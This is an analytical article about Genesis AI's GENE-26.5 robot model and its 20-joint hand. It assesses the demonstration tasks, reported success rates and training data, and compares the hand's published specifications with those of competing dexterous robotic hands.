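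Genesis AI says every driven joint of its own hand is back-drivable, meaning it yields to a push, but Zhu and colleagues found that the joints of a Wuji Hand did not move when pushed. If the filmed hands were Wuji Hands, the robot probably handled eggs and straws without much help from yielding finger joints. That would be a good result for the model, but it would leave the benefit of back-drivable joints untested.

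### Positioning a pipette and a cap

Genesis AI judges manipulation tasks by five qualities: how accurately the robot must place things, how well it must time its movements, how many different contacts it makes at once, how closely it must coordinate those contacts, and how much it relies on tools. The company chose tasks that combine these demands in different ways, but it has not published measured errors for any of the tasks.

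The laboratory task depends most on accurate placement. The robot picks up a pipette, pushes it into a disposable tip, moves liquid from a beaker to a tube, and ejects the tip. It then screws a cap onto the tube, nudges a small button to open a centrifuge (a machine that spins samples to separate them), and places the tube in the rotor.

A long tool makes millimetre precision harder because it magnifies errors in the grip. If the end of the pipette is 20 cm from the fingers, a one-degree tilt in the hand moves it about 3.5 mm. To keep the end within 1 mm of its target without correction, the robot would have to control the angle to within about 0.3 degrees.

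If its cameras show where the end of the pipette is, the robot can correct some of this error by moving its arm, even when the pipette sits slightly crooked in its fingers. The pipette's taper may also help by sliding it towards the centre of a tip once it has entered the opening. The completed task therefore shows that the whole system was accurate enough, but not that each finger joint was accurate to a fraction of a degree.

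The tube's cap is about 1 cm wide, so a quarter turn moves its rim by about 8 mm. If the thumb and a finger do the turning, they have to travel that far in opposite directions while keeping the cap level, because a tilted cap can jam on the thread. To continue turning, they have to let go, move back and take a new grip, unless the wrist does the turning. If the other hand holds the tube, errors in both arms affect the alignment.

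A laboratory would also want to know how accurately the robot measures liquid. The company has not published the volumes the robot transferred, how much they varied, or how often it completed the whole procedure.

### Cracking an egg and moving a tomato

The cooking task lasts four minutes and has more than 20 steps. The robot uses a towel, salt mill, whisk, knife, spatula and frying pan, and at one point it wipes egg yolk off its fingers.

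To crack an egg with one hand, the robot has to grip the shell firmly enough to break it, then pull the halves apart without crushing them. This is difficult because the shell suddenly stops resisting the fingers when it breaks. If a thumb is moving at 5 cm per second at that moment and its motor takes 80 milliseconds to respond to a stop command, the thumb travels another 4 mm and may go through the yolk. With a delay of 9 milliseconds, it travels less than half a millimetre. Genesis AI measured these delays in an arm joint with the old and new control software respectively, and the delay in the fingers could be different.

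TechRadar noticed that the robot wore latex gloves in the egg clip, so the clip provides little evidence about soft coverings. The egg touched latex, whose friction and stiffness may differ from those of the material on Genesis Hand 1.0. The clip does show that a robot can sometimes crack an egg this way while wearing ordinary gloves, which would be useful in a kitchen because a cook can change them when they get dirty.

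The robot prepares the tomato with both hands, one turning it while the other cuts. It then has to move the pieces with the knife. A knife magnifies errors as a pipette does, so one degree of tilt moves the end of a 15 cm blade by about 2.6 mm. According to the technical post, the robot rests the knife against the cutting board while changing its grip. The board provides some of the support that would otherwise require extra fingers, much as people push a coin against a table to pick it up.

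Using the board to handle the knife is sensible, and it suggests that GENE-26.5 has learned to use the surroundings as well as the hand. But a simpler hand could use the board too, so the clip is weaker evidence for the value of 20 joints.

### Coordinating the fingers of one hand

In a follow-up to the smoothie task, the robot handles a drinking straw in a plastic cover and flips the straw around within one hand. The straw and cover are both fragile and translucent, so a camera may have trouble finding their edges, and a grip that is slightly too strong can crush the straw.

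One way to flip a straw is to pinch it between the thumb and a finger and push one end with another finger, so that it turns about the point where it is held. The pinch has to be loose enough to let the straw turn but tight enough not to drop it, and the pushing finger has to follow the end of the straw as it moves. Genesis AI says several fingers have to move in sync, but does not specify which ones its robot uses. A simple gripper could flip the straw only by putting it down, pushing it against something, or passing it to another gripper.

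The straw task is probably the best evidence in the launch material of finger coordination, because the movement takes place inside one hand. In many of the other tasks, the arms could be making most of the important movements while the fingers only grip.

The four-object task tests whether a hand can use its fingers for several jobs at once. Picking up the fourth object is harder than picking up the first because most of the hand is already occupied. Sorting the objects into bins is also difficult because the robot has to release one while holding the others.

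Genesis AI presents this task as a way to save time. The hand carries four objects from the table to the bins in one trip, while a gripper that holds one object at a time needs four trips. If the bins are beside the objects, the extra time needed to arrange four grips could cancel out the saving. The company has not published a timed comparison. Sorting objects into bins also requires much less accuracy than capping a tube.

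### Solving a Rubik's Cube with two hands

In the Rubik's Cube task, the robot has to hold most of the cube still while turning one layer, and the layers have to line up before the next turn. On a standard cube, about 57 mm wide, stopping a turn five degrees early leaves that layer's corners roughly 3.5 mm out of place, which can block a turn in another direction.

Genesis AI explains that a separate program chooses each move to solve the cube, and the system translates that move into an ordinary-language instruction for GENE-26.5 to carry out. Because the separate program does the reasoning about the puzzle, the clip is evidence only of the model's ability to handle the cube, although Genesis AI says in its press release that the task requires "high-speed reasoning".

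This arrangement makes the robot more tolerant of mistakes. The program chooses moves in a closed loop, which means that each command takes account of the results of earlier ones. If the robot turns the wrong layer, the program can calculate a new solution from there, but it cannot help if the robot drops the cube and cannot pick it up.

The technical post calls this the first Rubik's Cube solution by a general-purpose two-armed robot, to the company's knowledge, and names OpenAI's one-handed robot of 2019 as an important predecessor. The two achievements are hard to compare because a one-handed robot has to support the cube and turn its layers with the same fingers, while a two-armed robot can hold the cube in one hand and turn it with the other but has to keep its arms aligned. The press release also mentions "precise wrist control", which suggests that the wrists supplied some of the turning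 movement. The task may therefore test the arms more, and the fingers less, than it first appears to.

### Handling cables, tape and liquids

Unlike a cube, a cable changes shape when a robot picks it up. Pulling one end can move the other end or bend the middle, depending on how stiff the cable is and where it touches other things. A robot therefore can't simply repeat the same movements each time.

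In the wiring task, the robot gathers cables into a bundle, hangs them on stands and wraps them in tape. Genesis AI calls this a "holy grail" for the car industry. The tape makes the task harder because it sticks to the fingers as well as the cables. To wrap the bundle tightly, the robot has to keep the tape stretched while winding it around the cables, and probably has to pass the roll between its hands.

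The smoothie task combines solid ingredients, soft materials and liquids. The company says the robot follows language instructions from raw ingredients to finished drink. It has published less detail about this task than about cooking or pipetting, so it is hard to tell which steps would challenge the fingers. Pouring a drink, for example, depends mainly on the arm and wrist as long as the hand keeps a firm grip.

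### Playing the piano and following a path

Piano playing tests speed. A single GENE-26.5 model controlled the robot in the other tasks, but Genesis AI trained a separate controller for the piano using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards for good results. The company trained this controller in simulation, using human demonstrations as a guide. It filmed the robot playing *Ferris Wheel* and part of *Rush E*.

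A piano suits this kind of training because the keys are always in the same place and the controller knows in advance which ones to press. The keys are also wide enough to allow small errors in aim. A white key is about 23 mm wide, so a 15 mm fingertip aimed at its centre can miss by 4 mm in either direction without touching the next key. Pressing the right keys at the right time is harder than aiming at a single key.

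Notebookcheck's *Amazing fine motor control* reports a piano-playing speed of about 130 keystrokes per minute. Genesis AI describes the performance as "ultra-fast" and at a human level. A pianist playing four notes per beat at 120 beats per minute makes 480 keystrokes per minute with one hand, so 130 is not very fast by that standard. The reported rate may be an average that includes slower passages.

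Genesis AI uses the piano task to demonstrate its control software, which turns the movements the model generates into motor commands. Delays can build up at several stages. The company's own software updates the commands 500 times per second, runs both arms on one network, and reserves part of the computer's processor for controlling them so that other programs cannot delay a command.

The evidence for the improvement comes from the arms. Their average error in the circle test was about 2 mm instead of 20, and the delay in one joint was 9 milliseconds instead of 80. The company says adjusting the settings can reduce the delay to about 3 milliseconds.

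The error caused by a delay is roughly:

error ≈ speed × delay

In the circle test, the arm moved at about 118 mm per second. If its delays were similar to those in the single joint, lag explains roughly half of the error with each version of the software. The rest could come from the controller letting the arm drift off the path, or from imperfections in the motors and gears.

This also explains how an arm with an average error of 2 mm can do a job that requires an accuracy of 1 mm. At 20 mm per second, a 9-millisecond delay puts the arm only about 0.2 mm behind. The robot can move quickly between the beaker and the tube, then slow down to insert the pipette.

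The new software can also make an arm behave like a spring with a damper, which engineers call *impedance control*. In a simple form, the arm pushes with this force:

F = K(x_target − x) + D(v_target − v)

x is the arm's position, v is its speed, and K and D set the stiffness and damping. If K is 0.5 newtons per millimetre and a table stops the arm 4 mm short of its target, the arm pushes on the table with 2 newtons. With a higher K, the arm follows a path more closely in free space but pushes harder when the target is slightly wrong.

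Even when the arm places the palm accurately, the fingers add their own errors, which the company has not published. In the earlier example of a finger with three bending joints, a one-degree error at each joint moved the fingertip by about 2.5 mm, more than the arm's average error in the circle test. The piano clips show that the fingers were fast and accurate enough to play, but they include no measurements of speed or accuracy.

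### Success rates over a long task

Notebookcheck reports that, according to figures Genesis AI gave Business Insider, the robot succeeded at many individual steps 90–95% of the time, but cracking an egg with one hand and moving sliced tomato with a knife worked only about 50–60% of the time. Particle.news' *Genesis AI Debuts Robotic Model GENE-26.5* attributes the same figures to Zhou and says the higher rates applied to most of the cooking steps.

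A success rate of 95% sounds high, but a long task gives the robot many chances to fail. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is the product of their success rates. For 20 steps at 95%, this is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The robot would therefore finish only about 36% of its attempts without a failure. At 90% per step, it would finish about 12%.

Recovery changes the result considerably. If a robot notices that a step has failed and can try once more, a step with success rate p then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)². A step that works 95% of the time becomes one that works 99.75% of the time. The table applies this to a task with 18 ordinary steps and two difficult ones, using 55% for the difficult steps:

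| Ordinary steps | Difficult steps | Chance of completing all 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90%, no retries | 55%, no retries | 5% |
| 95%, no retries | 55%, no retries | 12% |
| 95%, one retry each | 55%, no retries | 29% |
| 95%, one retry each | 55%, one retry each | 61% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Genesis AI has not published how often its robot finishes preparing the meal. The steps may also not be independent. For example, a badly placed tomato could be harder both to cut and to move. If failures occurred together like this, they would be concentrated in fewer attempts, and a perfect run would be more likely than the calculation suggests.

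Some mistakes are also easier to repair than others. A robot that misses the salt mill can reach for it again, but one that crushes an egg needs another egg and may have to remove shell from the bowl. A robot that leaves a few pieces of tomato behind can still make an acceptable meal, so whether it succeeded depends on what counts as failure.

The figures are consistent with an unedited film of a complete meal. With a 12% chance of a perfect run, a film crew would need about eight attempts on average to get one. Genesis AI has not said how many attempts it made. The cooking clip is good evidence that the robot can finish the task, but not that it usually does. Zhou made a stronger claim in the press release, saying that robots could now take on work previously limited to human hands and do so "reliably, at scale".

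It is also unclear how many attempts the percentages are based on. If the robot cracked 11 eggs in 20 attempts, the measured rate would be 55%, but the true rate could plausibly range from about 33% to 75%. The company tests its models much more extensively in simulation, but those tests do not measure success rates on the filmed tasks.

To finish at least 90% of its 20-step attempts without retries, a robot would need to complete each step successfully about 99.5% of the time. Moving from 95% to 99.5% means eliminating nine out of ten failures. This is one reason a robot can look nearly ready in a video and still need a lot of work before a factory can run it unattended.

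### Speed compared with a person

The clips run at normal speed, and Genesis AI labels them autonomous, meaning nobody controlled the robot remotely. Some Reddit users quoted by Notebookcheck still doubted that the scenes were genuine.

The robot worked at about 60–70% of normal human speed. At that rate, a person would finish the four-minute cooking task in roughly two and a half minutes, and the robot would need about 12 hours to match an eight-hour shift. This could be acceptable in a laboratory that runs experiments overnight, but less so in a restaurant kitchen at lunchtime. The comparison leaves out the time spent on failures and retries.

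Notebookcheck's introduction gives a 60–70% success rate for difficult tasks, but the body of the article gives 50–60% and uses 60–70% for speed. The introduction probably gives the speed figure by mistake, because Particle.news also reports 50–60% for the difficult cooking steps.

### How much training each skill needed

The robot had practised the filmed tasks. For most of the difficult skills, Genesis AI used less than an hour of robot data each.

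Particle.news' *Genesis AI Debuts GENE-26.5 and Human-Like Hand* gives a lower figure of under 30 minutes of robot trials per complex skill, plus hours of glove recordings. That figure might come from the company's separate tests on new tasks, which used 20 to 30 minutes of data each. The company's own limit of one hour is the safer figure for the filmed skills.

At an hour of data per skill, the cooking task would require over 20 hours if each of its more than 20 steps were a separate skill. The real total is probably lower, since some steps are easy and others use similar movements. Notebookcheck reports that the cooking demonstration required several hundred recorded movement sequences. Many of these were probably recordings of single steps, since 300 recordings of the entire four-minute meal would have taken 20 hours.

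Genesis AI says one model performed all the tasks except the piano. This is consistent with task-specific training, because engineers can train a single model on examples of cooking, pipetting and wiring, then use it for all three. The result shows that learning one task did not stop the model from doing another. It does not show that the model could cook in an unfamiliar kitchen without further training, and Genesis AI describes that kind of immediate use as a goal.

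Notebookcheck reports that the robot can learn a new piano piece in about an hour. This figure should not be added to the others or compared directly with them, because the piano controller learned in simulation, where software can run many attempts at once.

The amount of data needed per task matters commercially. If a customer wants ten new skills, collecting an hour of robot data for each is manageable. But a model trained on an hour of data per skill may still fail too often, and the company has not published how much more data it takes to raise a success rate from 55% to 95%.

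### What Eno did in June

Forbes reporters saw an early prototype of Eno at work in San Carlos in June 2026. According to Humanoid Guide's summary of their report, the robot used both hands to bundle wires and wrap them in electrical tape. It fumbled during the task but recovered.

This is better evidence of recovery than a polished clip. Tape rarely sticks exactly the same way twice, so a robot that only replayed a fixed sequence would probably have failed after the first mistake. The visit also makes it less likely that the launch video relied on tricks, although Genesis AI chose the tasks and prepared the room. The summary omits the number of fumbles and how long the robot took to recover.

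In a second demonstration, Eno transferred liquid between its two arms, capped a tube and put it into a centrifuge. Forbes reported millimetre-level precision, and the team said it had not modified the laboratory equipment. Larger buttons, wider openings or special holders could have made the job much easier. However, a successful insertion does not measure the robot's error, because there is some clearance between the tube and the centrifuge.

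These demonstrations may be the closest available evidence about the company's own hand. Genesis AI calls Eno's hands proprietary, and their description matches that of Genesis Hand 1.0. Humanoid Guide also mentions fingers of different lengths and joints that give when pushed, unlike those of the Wuji Hand that Zhu and colleagues tested.

Some doubt remains because Paxton identified Wuji hands in a Genesis AI wiring task in July, a month after the company unveiled Eno. Genesis AI may have kept using bought hands on older robots while it built its own, or fitted bought hands to some Eno prototypes. The description of the hands could also have come from the company rather than from an examination of the robot on show.

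If the hands Forbes saw were the company's own, they could already do two of the harder jobs from the launch video about six weeks after its release. Transferring a model from one hand to another is difficult because the same command can produce a different movement or force. A quick transfer would support the company's plan to improve the hardware without restarting training. But Genesis AI has not published how much new robot data it needed for Eno or compared the two hands on the same task.

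The tabletop tasks also do not test the prototype's limits on payload and battery life. Humanoid Guide lists a payload of about 3 to 5 kg per arm and a working battery life of around four to six hours, and says the company was still improving both. A tube or a roll of tape weighs far less than 3 kg, so neither demonstration shows whether the fingers could hold a load that heavy, or for how long.

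Marchandon and Sterling reported that by November Genesis AI was designing its own motors, gearboxes and other moving parts as well as its hands. The arm measurements from May were made on a supplier's arms, so they may not apply to the robots that customers receive. In a statement quoted by Dina, Zhou described the aim as a robot that "works reliably in the real world, day after day". The company had not published success rates from its customer trials.

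## How the design compares with other dexterous hands

In May 2026, Genesis AI's chief executive, Zhou Xian, estimated that the company competes with "50 or 100 robotic hand companies", according to AIChief's *Khosla-backed robotics startup Genesis AI has gone full-stack, demo shows*, a repost of a TechCrunch interview. At least one of them, China's Wuji Technology, now makes a hand that appears to match everything Genesis AI has published about its own.

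### Specifications

The table uses makers' figures where possible, but those for the Wuji hands come from resellers and a product directory. "Unpublished" means that Genesis AI has not released the figure. A dash means that the table has no figure, though the maker may have published one.

| Hand | Driven joints / all joints | Position of motors | Weight | Force or load | Touch sensing | Price and availability |
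| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genesis Hand 1.0 | 20 / unpublished | Probably in the hand | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | No separate sale announced |
| Wuji Hand | 20 / 20 | In the joints | About 0.6 kg | 15 N at fingertip, 10 kg load | None | $16,000, on backorder |
| Wuji Hand 2 | 20 / 20 | In the joints | About 0.6 kg | 10 kg load | Fingertips, in some versions | $16,000, in production |
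| ROBOTIS HX5-D20 | 20 / 20 | In the joints | 0.97 kg | 14 N at fingertip, 15 kg load | Fingertips | $7,704, on backorder |
| OmniHand 3 Ultra-M | 20 / – | In the hand | 0.63 kg | 5 kg load | Fingertips and palm | Launched in 2026 |
| 1X NEO hand | 22 / 22, plus 3 in the wrist | Forearm | – | 45 N at fingertip | Fingertips and other surfaces | Comes with a $20,000 robot |
| Tesla Optimus hand | – / 22, plus 3 in the forearm | Forearm | – | – | Yes | Robot due in late 2027 |
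| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 20 / 24 | Forearm | – | – | In some versions | Long-established research hand |
| LEAP Hand | 16 / 16 | In the joints | – | 2 kg hung from a fingertip | – | Open-source design |
| OmniHand 2025 | 10 / 16 | – | About 0.5 kg | 5 kg load | Optional | $5,730 with touch sensing |

Sources differ on several of these figures, including the weight of the first Wuji Hand, which ranges from 420 to 900 g. About 600 g is the best supported. Among reseller pages, MYBOTSHOP's *Wuji Robotic Hand v1.0* lists less than 600 g for the "skeleton", and Robotics Center of Silicon Valley's *Wuji Dexterous Hand* lists 580 g. Humanoid.Guide's directory entry, *WUJI Hand*, lists 900 g alongside dimensions of 50 × 50 × 50 cm. Those dimensions are too large for a human-sized hand, so 900 g is probably the weight of the packed box.

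The lowest weight, 420 g, is the least reliable. It comes from Silicon Valley Robotics Center's *Wuji Hand*, which also describes the hand as cable-driven and lists electromagnetic sensors and a 768-point pressure map. Wuji's glove uses electromagnetic sensors, so the reseller may have mixed up the two products. The skeleton figure may leave out the covering and the mount, so a hand ready for use could weigh more than 600 g.

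Prices for the same hand vary even more. Humanoid.Guide and Robotics Center of Silicon Valley both list it at $16,000, while Silicon Valley Robotics Center's *Wuji Dexterous Hand*, apparently another version of the same shop's page, lists it from $5,500. The higher price is safer to plan with because two sources give it. Robotic Gizmos repeats a claim from a September 2025 social media post that the hand has a 20 kg grip, twice the load resellers now list.

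The maker's shop page, ROBOTIS's *HX5-D20-MLT [Left Hand]*, lists the HX5-D20 at 970 g and $7,703.85, so the 0.6 kg and $5,500 in Humanoid.Guide's *HX5-D20* are probably early estimates.

### Hands with 20 joints and built-in motors

The Wuji Hand 2 is the closest match to Genesis Hand 1.0. According to Humanoid.Guide's *WUJI HAND 2*, it has 20 degrees of freedom, back-drivable direct-drive joints and a soft outer covering, and it measures 180 × 80 × 40 mm, about the size of an adult's hand. Genesis AI lists the same properties for its own hand.

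One important difference in the first Wuji Hand was that its fingers did not move when Zhu and colleagues pushed on them. This agrees with Humanoid.Guide's description of its joints as "self-locking". Wuji seems to have changed this in the second version, although nobody has yet published the same test on it.

Wuji Technology also offers a matching glove. Its model in *wuji-description*, the company's public collection of computer models for simulating its products, has a transmitter at the base and receiver coils at the fingertips, the same kind of electromagnetic tracking that Genesis AI uses. The collection, which Wuji updated in November 2026, has two current versions of the Wuji Hand 2. Only the later version has touch sensors, with one pad on each fingertip.

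Genesis AI unveiled its hand about a month before the Wuji Hand 2 debuted at a robotics conference in June 2026, so it did not copy the design from Wuji's finished product. But the published description of the Genesis hand no longer sets it apart. AIChief's article says its human size and shape are the key difference from the two-finger grippers that many robotics companies use, but these features do not distinguish it from other five-fingered hands.

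The hand could still be distinctive in how closely it matches a human one. Two robotic hands can both have 20 joints and a length of 180 mm but have thumbs set at different angles or knuckles that bend around different axes. Such differences would affect how well glove recordings transfer. Genesis AI could show a closer match by publishing the hand's segment lengths and joint axes, as Wuji has done in its simulation models.

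The HX5-D20 shows how much hands that fit the same description can differ. It measures 243 × 128 × 65 mm, so its bounding box has about 3.5 times the volume of the Wuji Hand 2's. ROBOTIS promotes it as direct-drive, but Knittle (2026), in *Product Highlight*, gives its motors a gear ratio of 323:1, which probably makes the fingers hard to push back. In return, the hand can hold 15 kg with its fingers wrapped around an object, with a peak of up to 20 kg according to a ROBOTIS engineer.

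The OmniHand 3 Ultra-M comes from AGILINK, a company that grew out of the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT. AGIBOT (2026) lists a load of only 5 kg but extensive touch sensing, with cameras in the fingertips and a pressure array in the palm. The hand opens or closes in 0.3 seconds. The Sharpa Wave, from Singapore, also has fingertip cameras. It has 22 driven joints, two more than the Genesis hand.

The hands in Genesis AI's launch video were probably Wuji Hands, so the video may be the best demonstration by a hand of this type. A learned model controlled the hands and completed most cooking steps 90–95% of the time and the hardest ones 50–60% of the time. None of the hand makers has published success rates for a task of similar difficulty.

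A ROBOTIS video shows the HX5-D20 adjusting its grip on objects such as a cake by touch. ROBOTIS's *HX5-D20 Grasping with Tactile Sensor Feedback* includes the control code, so other owners can repeat the test, but no success rate. The code appears to be a conventional program written by engineers, not a learned model. Sharpa's robot played cards with visitors at the CES trade fair in January 2026, picking single cards from a deck. This takes fine fingertip control, but the published account does not cover how the robot was controlled or how often it dropped a card.

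AGIBOT reports that its robots load tablets for inspection at a plant in Nanchang, handling about 3,000 units per shift with less than 4% of the time lost to stoppages. These figures are much stronger evidence of reliability than a short clip, but AGIBOT does not say which hands or grippers the robots use, so the results can't be attributed to the Ultra-M.

*RAPID Hand* also describes a 20-joint research hand. The hand's cameras, touch sensors and joint sensors deliver data within 7 milliseconds of each other. This matters for training because a model can learn to link a touch reading to the wrong image if the reading arrives after the matching one.

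### Hands with motors in the forearm

The 1X NEO hand has more driven joints than Genesis Hand 1.0, and its published figures are much more complete. 1X lists 22 driven joints in the fingers and palm and three in the wrist, all back-drivable. Touch sensors in the hand's skin measure sideways force as well as pressure, so they can detect the start of a slip. The hand is also waterproof and food-safe, so the robot can wash its hands. A cooking robot needs similar protection, and Genesis AI's robot wore latex gloves to crack eggs.

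1X lists a maximum fingertip force of 45 newtons, about three times the figures for the Wuji Hand and HX5-D20. The comparison is not quite fair, because the force depends on the finger's position. 1X lists a peak torque of 2.6 N·m at the base knuckle, which would produce about 29 newtons at the tip of a straight 90 mm finger. The fingertip would have to be within 58 mm of the knuckle to reach 45 newtons, as it is when the finger is bent. Even 29 newtons is about twice what the other two makers list, which fits the argument that forearm motors can be stronger.

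In 1X's videos, NEO builds with Lego, picks coins out of a wallet, zips up a jacket, screws in a light bulb and plugs in a USB-C charger. These are demanding tasks for fingers, but 1X gives no success rates and does not say whether a learned model or a remote operator controlled the hands. The videos therefore show what the hardware can do, but very little about how well the robot works on its own.

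Humanoid.Guide's *NEO Gets New Hands* (2026) concludes that each of 1X's figures has precedent but that the combination is rare. It also says durability is the claim that most needs independent testing, because cables stretch, fray and snap. 1X reports more than two million cycles for the wrist under load.

AGILINK also sells a cable-driven hand, the OmniHand 3 Ultra-T. Machine Heart's *The Toughest Dexterous Robotic Hand Yet* describes it as having 22 joints plus three in the wrist and weighing less than 500 g. The version with built-in motors weighs 630 g, but the lower figure leaves out the forearm motors, which the arm also has to carry. Those motors sit closer to the elbow, where their weight is easier to move. The company says a technician can replace a cable in under ten minutes.

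Tesla's hand is the best known of this type, but the public evidence for it is the weakest. The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors* reports 22 degrees of freedom in the hand, three in the forearm and a soft layer over the fingers and palm. Electrek reported that a person was controlling the hand remotely when Tesla first demonstrated it.

It is unclear how many of the 22 joints move independently. According to TeslaMagz, a patent for the next version describes 25 motors in each forearm, enough for every joint in the hand and wrist. But TeslaMagz also says each finger has three control cables, which can control at most three joints separately. If both details are right, some joints must be linked together or spring-loaded.

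On 5 December 2026, Tesla's British branch posted a video of an Optimus hand assembling a watch, picking up a raspberry and rolling a coin across its fingers. 박 (2026), in *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시* (roughly, "Tesla's robot hand assembles a watch and gently picks up a raspberry"), presumes this was a concept film promoting an exhibition. The video should not count as a demonstration until Tesla explains how it was made.

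The strongest published result for a hand with forearm motors is still from 2019, when OpenAI used a Shadow Dexterous Hand to solve a Rubik's Cube one-handed. A separate program chose the turns, and a model trained in simulation moved the fingers. The hand succeeded in 60% of attempts when the solution needed 15 turns, and in 20% when it needed 26, the most difficult case. Genesis AI's two-handed robot has solved a cube on film, but the company has not published its success rate.

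### Simpler and cheaper hands

A hand with half as many motors can have almost the same load and repeatability figures. The OmniHand 2025, an older product from AGIBOT, has ten driven joints and six more that move with them. AGIBOT's *OmniHand Technical Specifications* (2026) lists a grip of at least 5 kg and a fingertip that returns to within 0.3 mm of the same point. The 20-joint Ultra-M has the same 5 kg load, and its fingertip returns to within 0.2 mm. RobotShop's *AgiBot OmniHand 2025 w/ Tactile (Left)* lists the simpler hand with touch sensors at $5,730, about a third of the price of a Wuji Hand.

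The extra ten motors are worth having only for tasks that need the fingers to move separately. The simpler hand would probably do just as well at picking boxes off a shelf, as Eno does in one company photograph.

Honda prioritized strength and used fewer joints. Honda's *A robotic hand that can manipulate objects like a human* describes a hand with 16 driven joints that can press with 50 newtons at the fingertip for up to 150 seconds. The hand has completed more than 450,000 test cycles, including 24,000 in which it lifted 5 kg. A busy warehouse robot would do that many lifts in only two or three days. Honda's figures are still more useful than most because the company states how long the hand can hold the force and how much of the test was under load.

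Two open-source designs are aimed at laboratories. The MIDAS Hand from Zhu and colleagues has 16 joints, 13 of them driven, weighs 700 g and has 283 touch points that each measure force in three directions. The LEAP Hand has 16 driven joints, and Shaw, who developed it, calls the LEAP series the most widely used platform for research on dexterous manipulation. At the bottom of the price range, Hugging Face's *We're open-sourcing "The Amazing Hand", a fully 3D printed robotic hand* (2025) provides plans for an eight-joint hand whose parts cost less than €200.

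Because researchers have used the LEAP Hand widely, it has a record of failures, which most commercial hands lack. That record is more useful to a buyer than a clip of one success. Remote operators lifted an egg with the hand in only 40% of attempts, while in simulation a learned controller turned a cube a median of 71 times in a row.

### What joint counts and loads leave out

Makers count joints in different ways. The NEO hand has 25 degrees of freedom with the wrist and 22 without it, and the OmniHand 2025 could be described as a 16-joint or a ten-joint hand. Humanoid.Guide quotes Dar Sleeper, 1X's head of product, complaining that many of the 22 joints competitors advertise are "usually just spring-loaded". This argument benefits 1X, but spring-loaded joints do differ from actively driven ones. Genesis AI at least specifies that its hand's 20 degrees of freedom are *active*.

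Load ratings are harder to interpret because they depend on how the hand holds the object. MYBOTSHOP lists a 5 kg two-finger pinch for the Wuji Hand and a fingertip force of about 15 newtons. If two fingertips press on opposite sides of a smooth block, the most weight that friction can hold is:

W = 2 × μ × F

A 5 kg block weighs 49 newtons. If two fingertips each press on it with 15 newtons, the coefficient of friction would have to be at least 1.6 to hold it, which is more than most rubbery surfaces provide. The test object may have had a handle or a ledge that rested on the fingers, in which case the rating measures the strength of the finger joints more than that of the pinch.

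Fingers that lock also have an advantage in such tests, because friction in their gears can carry much of the weight when a bag hangs from the curled fingers. A back-drivable hand has to use its motors. Genesis Hand 1.0 could therefore have a lower load rating than the first Wuji Hand and still handle an egg better.

Force figures have a similar weakness when makers don't state how long the hand can sustain the force. Each motor in the HX5-D20 produces at most 1.03 N·m, its stall torque. ROBOTIS lists a force of 14 N, which would take all of that torque at a fingertip 74 mm from the joint, so it is probably a brief maximum and not a force the finger could hold for minutes.

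### Tests that could rank hands

The Kapandji test, which doctors developed for patients, measures how far the thumb can reach. The patient touches ten points with the tip of the thumb, starting on the side of the index finger, moving across the fingertips and ending where the little finger meets the palm. Each point reached adds one to the score. According to Machine Heart, the OmniHand 3 Ultra-T scores a perfect ten. The test is quick and easy to repeat, but a thumb can reach all ten points and still be too weak or inaccurate to hold a needle.

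*Grasp taxonomies* cover more of the hand. A tester checks how many of the 33 catalogued human grasps a hand can form around real objects. Cheap hands can now form all 33, so the test is useful mainly for finding serious gaps in a design. Scoring how long each grasp lasts when someone pulls on the object would distinguish better between hands.

Standard objects let laboratories compare their results. Researchers at Yale, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley assembled the YCB set of household items, food packages, tools and toys, with instructions for using them in tests. For factory work, the American standards agency NIST has designed boards on which a robot inserts pegs, tightens nuts, meshes gears, plugs in connectors and routes cables. These boards are the closest standard equivalent of Genesis AI's wiring and laboratory tasks, and can be scored by time and number of parts assembled.

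The result of any task test depends on the arm, the cameras and the controller as well as the hand, so an excellent model could get a high score with a mediocre hand. To compare two hands fairly, a laboratory would mount both on the same arm and either have the same people operate them or train the same model with the same amount of data for each.

Fingertip repeatability avoids this problem because measuring it requires only the hand and a measuring instrument. The tester sends a finger to the same position many times and records how much its stopping point varies. A fingertip that always stops 3 mm to the left of its target is highly repeatable but inaccurate. Software can correct that constant error by aiming 3 mm to the right, but it cannot correct random variation in this way.

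The published figures for the hands are:

| Hand | Figure | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OmniHand 3 Ultra-M | ±0.2 mm | Repeatability |
| 1X NEO hand | ±0.2 mm | Positioning accuracy |
| OmniHand 2025 | 0.3 mm | Fingertip repeatability |
| Wuji Hand | ±1 mm | Repeatability |
| Genesis Hand 1.0 | Unpublished | |

The makers do not say whether the fingers carried a load during these tests. A load would take up slack in the gears or stretch the cables. If Genesis AI did use Wuji Hands for pipetting, the Wuji figure suggests that the fingers alone could have been off by the full millimetre the task allows, so the model must have used the cameras to correct much of the error. A more repeatable hand would leave the model with less to correct.

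Independent researchers have published results for few of these hands. Zhu and colleagues measured joint friction in the Wuji Hand and Sharpa Wave, and *Characterization, Analytical Planning, and Hybrid Force Control for the Inspire RH56DFX Hand* (Tan, Xie and Correll, 2026) studies a simpler commercial hand. The Shadow, LEAP and Allegro hands appear in many research papers because laboratories can buy or build them. Nobody outside Genesis AI has published measurements of Genesis Hand 1.0, and the company's launch documents include no scores on the standard tests.

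### Building a hand or buying one

Zhou told TechCrunch that the model "has always been the goal" and that the company went into hardware because it needed control over it. Genesis AI argues in its press release that owning every layer lets it fix a problem wherever the fix is easiest. For example, if glove recordings of a certain grip keep failing on the robot, the company's engineers can change the thumb's angle. A customer of Wuji or ROBOTIS would have to correct the mismatch in software or wait for the next version of the hand.

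1X also says that building its own motors, cables, skin and sensors helps it improve faster. By July 2026 it had made hundreds of the new hands and had the capacity to make 10,000 that year.

Cost may be the stronger reason for robot makers to build their own hands. Two Wuji Hands at $16,000 each cost $32,000, while 1X charges $20,000 for an entire NEO robot, including both hands. A company that bought its hands at list price could not compete with that, although large orders would bring the price down. 박 cites a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that hands will eventually make up 20–30% of a humanoid robot's hardware cost. A robot maker that buys its hands gives part of that to a supplier.

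Tariffs add to the cost of assembling robots in America with imported hands. Robotics Center of Silicon Valley lists a 28% import tariff on the Chinese-made Wuji Hand, which adds $4,480 to its $16,000 price. By November, Zhou wanted to sell in the United States first and use an American supply chain, which would be difficult with a Chinese hand.

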